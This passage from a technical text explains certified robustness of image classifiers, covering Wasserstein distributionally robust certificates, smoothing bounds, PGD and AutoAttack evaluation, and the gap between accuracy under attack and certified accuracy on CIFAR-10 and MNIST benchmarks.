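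Held-out data again give a far tighter guarantee for a finished model. The closed form gives the exact robust loss on every held-out example for any θ drawn from the posterior. With losses capped at 10, 10,000 held-out examples and β = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.12 to the average held-out loss. A model with an average robust loss of 0.7 would get a guarantee of about 0.82 for the capped loss, low enough to distinguish it from the model that always predicts 0.

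## Certificates against a bounded shift of the whole data distribution

The bounds on robust risk assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample and that an attacker then moves each one by at most ε. A new camera breaks the first assumption, and an attacker who moves a few inputs much further than ε and leaves the rest unchanged breaks the second. Distributionally robust optimisation covers both cases by bounding the expected loss under every distribution within a stated distance of the original. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

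### The cost of moving a distribution

The Wasserstein distance measures how much it costs to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan states how much of the probability at each input x moves to each input z, and c(z, x) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to z. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over plans from P to Q of the average of c(z, x)

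Suppose P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 4, Q puts half at 1 and half at 5, and the transport cost is the distance moved. Moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 has an average cost of 1, while moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 has an average cost of (5 + 3)/2 = 4. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible average cost, which is 1.

For classifiers, changing a label carries an infinite penalty, so only the features can move. The KL divergence used in PAC-Bayes bounds would be useless here because it is infinite whenever the new distribution puts weight on inputs that the old one never produces, as almost any shift of a finite data set does.

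### An average budget and a limit on every example

Let ρ be the attacker's maximum average cost. (The PAC-Bayes bounds used the same letter for a posterior.) Suppose a data set has four images, whose nearest misclassified inputs lie at distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. An attacker who can move every image by up to 0.1 causes two errors, for an error rate of 50%. An attacker who can move them by 0.1 on average has a total distance of 0.4 to distribute among them. Causing errors on the first three images uses 0.35, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move a tenth of the last image's probability, so the error rate is 77.5%.

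Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, describe a result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright that the worst-case attacker always starts with the errors that require the smallest perturbations and continues until the budget runs out.

A limit on every example corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest ε for which some plan moves no probability farther than ε. The ball of radius ε in this distance contains the distributions that an attacker can produce by moving each example at most ε. None of them can have a higher expected loss than the average of the largest losses in the individual balls, and an attacker who picks the worst shift for every example reaches that average:

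max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that the right-hand side is the robust risk. A plan that moves every example by at most ε also moves them by at most ε on average, so an attacker with only an average limit is at least as strong as one with a per-example limit.

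Attacks can reduce accuracy much more when the limit applies to the average shift across images rather than to each image. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 84.59% of unaltered images correctly, measuring shifts in the ℓ∞ norm. When each image could shift by at most 8/255, the strongest attack they tried reduced accuracy to 55.54%. When the same limit applied to the root-mean-square shift across images instead, accuracy fell to 25.19%, and when it applied to the average shift, accuracy fell to 12.89%.

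Certificates for single inputs also limit an attacker whose shifts are bounded only on average, because a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If the average ℓ2 shift is at most 36/255 and the attacker starts with the images that need the smallest shifts, the certified accuracies given earlier for the largest LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10 guarantee an accuracy of only 35.4%, compared with 81.7% when 36/255 is the limit for every image.

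### Putting a price on movement

Most networks come without certified radii, and searching over all distributions within the budget looks hopeless. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual formula that replaces this search with a separate problem for each example. Write ℓ(z) for the model's loss when input x has moved to z and kept its label. Then

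largest expected loss within budget ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ(x)] }

φ(x) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ c(z, x) ]

The number γ is a penalty per unit of movement, and φ(x) is the largest value of loss minus penalty that an attacker can reach by moving x. For any plan within the budget, the expected loss after the move equals the average of ℓ(z) − γc(z, x) plus γ times the average of c(z, x). The first term is at most the average of φ, and the second is at most γρ. Every γ therefore gives a valid upper bound on the expected loss, and when ℓ and c are continuous, the best γ gives the exact worst case.

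In this example, the loss is ℓ(z) = z², the cost is squared distance, and the inputs 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely. The ordinary expected loss is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25. For γ above 1, the attacker does best by moving x to γx/(γ − 1), which gives φ(x) = γx²/(γ − 1). The table shows the bound for ρ = 0.01.

| Price γ | γρ | Average of φ | Bound | Average squared shift at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
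| 2 | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.373 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.278 | 0.378 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.263 | 0.463 | 0.001 |

The best penalty is 6, at which the attacker uses exactly the budget by moving 0.1 to 0.12 and 0.7 to 0.84. The expected loss is then 0.36, so the bound is exact. With a limit of ε = 0.1 on each input, the attacker could reach only 0.34. The attacker with the average budget does better because it can shift the larger input more, where the loss rises faster.

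For a fixed γ, the bound is a straight line in ρ. At γ = 6 it is 0.30 + 6ρ, which touches the true worst case at ρ = 0.01 and lies above it elsewhere. At ρ = 0.04 the bound is 0.54 and the true worst case is 0.49, but at ρ = 0.25 the bound is 1.80 and the true worst case is 1.00.

### Why a high price makes the problem easy

Computing φ(x) means maximizing ℓ(z) − γc(z, x) over z, and for a network this expression may have many separate peaks. Suppose the loss is smooth, with a second derivative of at most K in every direction. Squared ℓ2 distance has a second derivative of 2, so the expression's second derivative is at most K − 2γ. If γ is greater than K/2, the expression is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. In the example, K is 2, and the attacker's gain is unlimited when γ is 1 or less. Sinha and colleagues give the condition as γ ≥ K because they allow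 any cost with a second derivative of at least 1.

The training method starts at a training example x, takes 15 gradient ascent steps on ℓ(z) − γc(z, x), and updates the weights to reduce the loss at the resulting point. The penalty γc(z, x) replaces the fixed radius used in projected gradient descent. If γ is large enough, training converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, up to a fixed error from the inexact ascent. The method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

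### From the training data to new data

The formula applies to any distribution, including the n training examples. A uniform convergence argument extends the bound to the unknown distribution D. With probability at least 1 − β, for every model in the class and every ρ,

largest expected loss within ρ of D ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training data + statistical term

All the quantities except the statistical term come from the data. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the attacker's changes to the training examples at penalty γ.

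When the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change, the statistical term grows with √(number of parameters / number of training examples). For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, this root is about 4, before including the theorem's unspecified constants. For comparison, a model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when they plot their certificates.

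The statistical term is again much smaller with a held-out test set. If the model and γ are fixed beforehand and the loss lies between 0 and M, then φ also lies between 0 and M, and Hoeffding's inequality replaces the statistical term with 0.012M for 10,000 examples and β = 0.05.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues first trained tiny networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. Ordinary training and training against a simple one-step attack produced lopsided boundaries. Their own method produced an almost symmetrical boundary, provided the network used ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

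The MNIST experiments used squared ℓ2 distance as the transport cost and set γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 norm of an image, or about 0.37. All the networks compared classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. The distributionally robust network made the fewest errors under projected gradient attacks with small budgets, but at large budgets it did worse than networks trained for ℓ∞ attacks.

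The plotted certificate stayed above their estimate of the worst-case test loss and was nearly tight around the average cost reached in training. It becomes uninformative for large shifts, however. Le and colleagues note that any misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the certificate divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the error rate. With γ = 0.37, the term γρ alone reaches 0.69 at ρ = 1.9, a root-mean-square shift of about 1.4. Beyond this, the certificate cannot exclude an error rate of 100%. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, the root-mean-square shift must be less than about 0.43, even if the average of φ is zero.

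The training method also helped a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, the attacker altered the state that followed each action. The researchers then changed the physics and measured, but did not certify, how many of 400 steps the program lasted. The method raised the average from 150 steps to 334 with a heavier pole, and from 190 to 399 with stronger gravity.

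### Where the certificate stops working

ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope jumps, so no finite K exists. For example, with the loss |z| and the input x = 0, the expression |z| − γz² has two peaks, at 1/(2γ) and −1/(2γ), however large γ is. If gradient ascent in a network stops at a peak that is not the highest, it underestimates φ and the certificate may be false.

Large budgets cause the same problem in smooth networks because they require a low penalty γ. At γ = 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the MNIST training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and they describe the method at such low values as a heuristic. A certificate needs concavity everywhere the attacker might go, so even the 98% figure is not quite a proof if it comes from the approximate check they suggest, which uses second derivatives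 at the training images. The method also suits ℓ2 better than ℓ∞, since squared ℓ∞ distance does not add curvature in every direction.

A bound on an average also gives no radius for any particular input. Finding a radius requires applying the formula to a single input, which bounds the loss within distance ε by γε² + φ(x). If this bound is below ln 2, the prediction cannot change within ε. With γ = 0.37 and φ(x) = 0.1, the radius would be about 1.27, provided someone has proved that the computed φ(x) is the true maximum. At deployment the label is unknown, so the predicted class has to replace it.

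A lower worst-case loss also does not always mean fewer errors. Suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 11% on every input and nine other classes 9.9% each. Its predictions are always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.2. A second model that always gives the true class 49% and a single rival 51% has a cross-entropy of only 0.71, even though every prediction is wrong. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at every positive budget, and that only losses equivalent to the 0-1 loss always rank models correctly. The certificate still limits the error rate, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

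### Later certificates

Random noise removes the need for a smooth network. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, classify one noisy copy of each input and bound how much the accuracy of this randomised model can change. If an input moves a distance t, its probability of a correct answer changes by at most 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1, which is the total variation distance between the noise around the old input and the noise around the new one. This function rises ever more slowly with t, so spreading an average shift unevenly cannot increase the total damage it allows. For an average ℓ2 shift of ρ,

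accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − [2Φ(ρ/(2σ)) − 1]

With σ = 0.5 and 70% accuracy under noise, the guaranteed accuracy is 62.0% for an average shift of 0.1 and 50.3% for 0.25. The guarantee holds for any base model.

Kumar and colleagues also add noise to the settings of an image transformation instead of to the pixels. In one test on CIFAR-10, the transformation multiplied the red, green and blue values by different factors and then rescaled the image, which can move it far outside any useful ℓ2 ball. They certified 87.1% accuracy for colour shifts of any size by keeping only one randomly chosen colour channel. This works because the rescaling cancels the factor applied to a single channel.

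The certificates for other noise took about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must reuse images, and the confidence probably applies to the test set rather than to new images.

Bai and colleagues give a faster estimate that uses only the slope of the loss. For small budgets, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus the permitted root-mean-square shift times the root-mean-square slope. In the example with ℓ(z) = z², this gives 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, slightly below the true value of 0.36. The accuracy bounds they derive from such estimates are accurate only to first order. Without a limit on the remaining error, these bounds are not certificates in the sense used here, although Bai and colleagues call them certified.

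Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on strong assumptions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares bounds for two robust training methods with those for ordinary training. It assumes bounded inputs and a bounded, L-Lipschitz loss. Under the Lipschitz condition, an average shift of ρ can raise the expected loss by at most Lρ. This bound is informative for networks with a small known L, but Kumar and colleagues point out that L becomes extremely large for ordinary deep networks. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies transformers that learn each task from examples in the prompt, and places the Wasserstein ball around a distribution of tasks instead of inputs.

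Robust training can also help without a certificate. In one test in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), it reduced the error from 1.088 to 0.973 on unshifted data, but only from 1.290 to 1.217 at the largest shift listed.

All these guarantees require the user to set a budget, and many realistic shifts are very large in pixel distance. In the earlier example, the share of night scenes rose from 50% to 90%, which moves 40% of the probability from day images to night images. If day and night images are an ℓ2 distance of 10 apart, the average shift is 4. With σ = 0.5, the noise-based bound is then vacuous, because it allows accuracy to fall by more than 99.9 percentage points.

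## Adversarial testing compared with certificates

Most networks have no useful certificate, so researchers measure their robustness by attacking them. Attacks are practical for much larger networks than proofs are, because an attack only has to find one harmful shift per input, while a proof has to cover every shift in the ball.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also forms part of several training methods described above. For an ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues write one step of it as

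x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α × sign(∇ℓ(h(x_t), y)) ]

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how fast the loss changes with each feature. The attack moves every feature by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any feature that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a careful tester repeats it from several. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

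The network used to explain layer-by-layer bounds, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5, also illustrates the attack. The attack starts at x = (1, 0) with ε = 0.8 and α = 0.2, and the loss rises as f falls. Both ReLUs are active along the path, so f = 1.5 + 2x₂, and each step lowers x₂ by 0.2 without changing x₁. After four steps the attack reaches (1, −0.8), where f is −0.1 and the prediction changes. With ε = 0.7, it stops at (1, −0.7), where f is 0.1. No allowed shift lowers f further, but running the attack does not prove this, and the proof required splitting the problem into cases.

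Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses much worse perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so 100,000 runs explore very little of it.

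Adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and updates the weights to reduce the loss at the altered image. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust networks, now lists 44.04% for it. Years of stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by about two points, which supports the conjecture, at least for networks trained this way.

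### AutoAttack

PGD is less reliable on other networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss it usually maximises.

The problem with cross-entropy comes from rounding. Suppose a network has two classes and the true class's score is 200 higher than the other's. The other class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Dividing both scores by 100 reduces the difference to 2 and restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little, but it worked much better after they divided the scores by a constant.

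Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which is computed from logits, a network's raw scores. For a correctly classified input, the DLR loss is minus the gap between the true class's score and the second-highest score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, so scores of 10, 7 and 2 give −3/8, as do scores of 1,000, 700 and 200.

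Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, also chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best standard setting of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the DLR loss, so most of the improvement came from the new loss.

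AutoAttack, which has become the standard test suite, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest shift that changes the prediction, again for nine target classes
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients cannot stop it

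An input counts towards accuracy under attack only if all four attacks fail. With 100 steps per run and 5,000 queries for Square Attack, testing an input that survives takes roughly 9,000 passes through the network, about as many as computing a smoothing certificate with 10,000 noisy copies.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They present the suite as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

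### Why a failed attack is not a proof

A defence can stop gradient attacks without making the network more robust. Suppose a program rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then test each altered input on the complete system. Flat regions of the score had already caused the same difficulty in the PDF experiments of 2013.

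Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this kind of failure in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In a 2020 paper separate from their study of altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues published further attacks adapted to individual defences. Mao and colleagues cite the 2018 and 2020 papers as evidence that defences without proofs are often brittle, and as a reason researchers turned to certification.

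AutoAttack can still overestimate a network's robustness. RobustBench lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. The two figures agree for most networks but differ for several unusual designs. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, in percent.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | How the better attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
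| MeanSparse added to the leading network | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation |
| Neural ODE block added to a trained network | 71.28 | 64.20 | Also tried adversarial examples made for the original network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | 30 restarts of Square Attack, plus Auto-PGD |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. Without MeanSparse, the original network has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack. Under AutoAttack, adding MeanSparse appeared to raise this by 1.6 points, but under the better attack the modified network is slightly less accurate than the original. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists 42.66% for the original network. MeanSparse appeared to raise this to 44.78%, but an adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%. Four other published defences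 on the CIFAR-10 list keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack itself.

Attacks can miss a vulnerable point even in a model that wasn't designed to obstruct them. For example, suppose a model has ten features, each of which the attacker can set anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Its score is 1 everywhere except in a small box, where every feature lies within 0.01 of 0.3 and the score falls to −1 at the centre. The score is flat outside the box, so PGD can succeed only if a random start lands inside it. The chance of that is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷ per start. Branch and bound would eventually find the point, because it has to account for every part of the ball.

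### Attacks and proofs on the same architecture

Comparing an attack score with a certificate is fair only if the network, the norm and ε are the same. CTBENCH comes close to meeting these conditions because every method trains the same CNN7 network, and Mao and colleagues report accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy. Each cell below gives, in percent, accuracy on unaltered images, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for an ℓ∞ ball. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR.

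| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.43 / ≈0 / 93.83 | 88.67 / ≈0 / 72.41 | 78.71 / ≈0 / 35.93 |
| EDAC | 99.51 / ≈0 / 95.02 | 89.18 / ≈0 / 72.42 | 78.95 / ≈0 / 42.48 |
| IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48 / 93.90 / 94.29 | 67.60 / 57.11 / 57.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 / 32.77 |
| SABR | 98.66 / 93.68 / 94.46 | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 |
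| TAPS | 98.56 / 93.95 / 94.66 | 74.44 / 61.27 / 62.62 | 49.96 / 35.25 / 35.69 |
| STAPS | 98.74 / 93.64 / 94.36 | 77.05 / 64.21 / 66.09 | 51.49 / 35.11 / 35.54 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 |

The entries of about zero are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on the first ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds per image. Running the verifier on all 10,000 images could take 116 days. If the first ten images are typical, the certified accuracy could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The result also does not show that the networks are vulnerable, because the verifier ran out of time.

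The attacks also differ slightly. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD with a branch-and-bound search on the others, a combination they describe as slightly stronger on networks with certified training.

On the MNIST test set, the TAPS network, which used certified training, is more robust than the PGD-trained network. Successful attacks show that the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy is at most 93.83%, while a proof shows that the TAPS network's is at least 93.95%. New attacks cannot reverse this result. The guaranteed lead is only 12 images in 10,000, and the EDAC network may be more robust than both.

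On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack is 0.52 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. If a new attack succeeded on 53 more test images, the MTL-IBP network would certainly be the more robust of the two. But the PGD-trained network classifies 78.71% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 54.28% for MTL-IBP, so certified training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images here, even if it reduces robustness only slightly.

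Attacks and proofs give similar bounds on the robustness of networks with certified training. One reason is that fewer of these networks' neurons switch on or off within the perturbation ball. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many such neurons after IBP training as after EDAC. With fewer of them, a verifier has fewer cases to check and an attack has a smoother loss to maximize, so both bounds move closer to the true value.

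### How large the gap is and where it comes from

In April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 was 73.71%. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and its developers used 300 million generated images to train it. Networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% at the same radius. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that Lipschitz-based methods lead at this radius, and the L-infinity distance nets of 2021 had already certified about 40%. The highest accuracy under attack is about 34 points above that 40%.

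These figures come from very different networks. RobustBench gives both numbers for one small network, trained with CROWN-IBP. Its accuracy is 32.64% under attack and 32.24% with a proof, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand the attack but have no proof.

For an adversarially trained network A and a certified network B, the difference between the two published figures is a sum:

accuracy of A under attack − certified accuracy of B
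= (accuracy of A under attack − robust accuracy of A)
+ (robust accuracy of A − robust accuracy of B)
+ (robust accuracy of B − certified accuracy of B)

The first bracket counts images on which nobody has yet found a successful attack. The second is the robustness given up to make proof possible, and the third is the looseness of the proof. The results in CTBENCH limit how large each part can be. At 2/255, with the PGD-trained network as A and MTL-IBP as B, the total is 8.0 points. Attacks already reduce B to 67.69%, so looseness of the proof accounts for at most 3.3 points. The other two brackets together account for at least 4.7 points, and dividing this amount between them would require better attacks or proofs for A. At 8/255, with EDAC as A, the total is 7.1 points, and looseness of the proof accounts for at most 0.6.

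Both totals are far smaller than 34 points. At 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench scores 31 points higher under attack than EDAC on CNN7, so most of the gap comes from larger networks, more training data and better training methods. These have not yet raised certified accuracy nearly as much. LipNeXt showed that a certifiable network can have billions of parameters, but its certificates are for ℓ2 perturbations.

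The looseness of the proof depends on the verifier as well as the network. Kaulen and colleagues list an MTL-IBP network at 2/255 with a certified accuracy of 51.35% from CROWN-type bounds alone and 63.24% from a complete verifier, which takes more computation. Nearly 12 percentage points of the network's apparent vulnerability were therefore due to the looser bounds.

The number of undiscovered attacks is harder to judge. Past results suggest that it is small for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack reduced the leading network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But this evidence is empirical, and most of it comes from attacks that follow gradients, which could all miss the same adversarial examples.

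Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and finds that adversarial training lowers accuracy by 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures match directly. The drop is larger for the small CNN7, which loses almost 13 points with PGD training and another 24 with MTL-IBP.

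Recent work tries to reduce this drawback by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on unaltered ones. An IBP term in the loss keeps the second network easy to certify. De Palma instead matches the internal values just before the last layer. Melis and colleagues report that, in a shared set-up, matching the probabilities gives up to 5.4 points higher certified accuracy than matching the internal values.

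### What each kind of evidence asserts

The table compares attacks with the certificates and bounds described above.

| Evidence | What it asserts | Inputs covered | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | This shift changes the prediction | One tested input | Certain, and easy to check | Up to about 9,000 passes with AutoAttack |
| Failed attack | Nothing beyond the shifts tried | One tested input | None | The same |
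| Lipschitz certificate or verifier's proof | No allowed shift changes the prediction | One input | Certain in exact arithmetic | One pass for Lipschitz networks, often minutes with branch and bound |
| Smoothing certificate | The same, for the smoothed classifier | One input | Usually 99.9% | 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
| Certified accuracy with a held-out bound | Robust risk is below a number | Fresh inputs from the same distribution, on average | 1 − β | One certificate per held-out input |
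| Uniform convergence or PAC-Bayes bound | The same, for a model or distribution over models chosen on the same data | Fresh inputs from the same distribution, on average | 1 − β | No held-out data, but usually vacuous for large networks |
| Wasserstein certificate | Expected loss is below a number | Every distribution within a budget | 1 − β with the sampling term | One inner maximisation per example |

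A developer looking for faults learns most from successful attacks, because each one is a concrete example to study. An operator deciding whether to trust one answer needs a certificate for that input. A buyer comparing two products needs a bound that holds for fresh inputs, because attacks and proofs on someone else's test images don't describe the buyer's own data.

Certificates give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy on the test set and attacks give an upper bound, so together they can also give a confidence interval for its robust accuracy on new data. The TAPS network on MNIST has a certified accuracy of 93.95% and an accuracy under attack of 94.66%. With 10,000 test images and β = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality allows 1.2 points of sampling error in each direction. If the test images had played no part in choosing the network, its robust accuracy on new digits would lie between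 92.7% and 95.9% with at least 90% confidence.

That condition probably fails, because Kaulen and colleagues cite CTBENCH as an example of the common practice of tuning on the test images. Bounds computed from the training data would not need held-out images, but they are too loose to help here.

### How a correct proof can mislead

Rounding can hide a vulnerability from PGD, and it caused the false certificates in Murray's tests. Cullen and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, where work on deployed systems led researchers to study rounding errors and attacks that exploit them. They recommend developing certification software the same way as OpenDP, an open privacy library whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it.

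The phrase "certified model" can also mislead, because it suggests that every answer has a certificate. The MTL-IBP network at 8/255 gives correct, certified answers for 35.41% of the test images. It classifies another 18.87% correctly when they are unaltered, but without a certificate, so an operator who accepts only certified answers rejects them. An operator who accepts every answer gets wrong answers on almost half of unaltered images and has no guarantee against an attack on that 18.87%.

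The attacker may also ignore the threat model, for example by rotating the image, and neither a certificate nor an AutoAttack score at the same radius covers such changes. But a tester can often search a new set of changes with existing tools, while a proof may need a new method. Robustness within the ball sometimes carries over to other changes. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training helped a lot with some, such as images reduced to their edges, but did badly on others, including changes in brightness.

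Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who can see the certified radius at a point knows that every smaller shift from there will fail and can skip those shifts in the search. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible, but the danger is limited. If the radius is at least as large as the largest shift the attacker can make, the attacker learns only that the attack will fail. The radius does help an attacker who can make larger shifts, but the certificate does not cover those shifts.

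They go too far when they suggest that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable, actionable information that certification currently provides. An input can lack a certificate because someone has altered it, because it lies near a boundary or because the proof is loose. For the adversarially trained networks in CTBENCH, the verifier certified none of the ten clean images it tried, so a missing certificate would be no evidence of an attack. The presence of a certificate does provide information when the attacker's limit is known, for the reason given at the start.

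Their complaints about computing requirements and testing are stronger. Papers rarely compare certification methods by memory, running time and how well the work divides among processors. Smoothing needs many passes through the model, but these can be split among any number of graphics cards that each have enough memory to run it. Bound propagation needs fewer passes but more memory, which limits the size of the network. The annual verification competition compares tools on equal terms but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data, because a radius of 2 around an example might contain all the other examples in one data set and none in another.

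Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that a partial guarantee still improves security. They agree but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead owners to neglect other protections. The second is that certification is still a research subject for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that people without that background will also read the claims and may overestimate them.

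Both answers depend on how people behave. Cullen and colleagues report no measurements of that, although they call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Attack-based scores carry the same risk of false confidence. Even users who understood the threat model perfectly would have been misled in the cases that Croce and Hein re-examined, because the published robust accuracies were too high.
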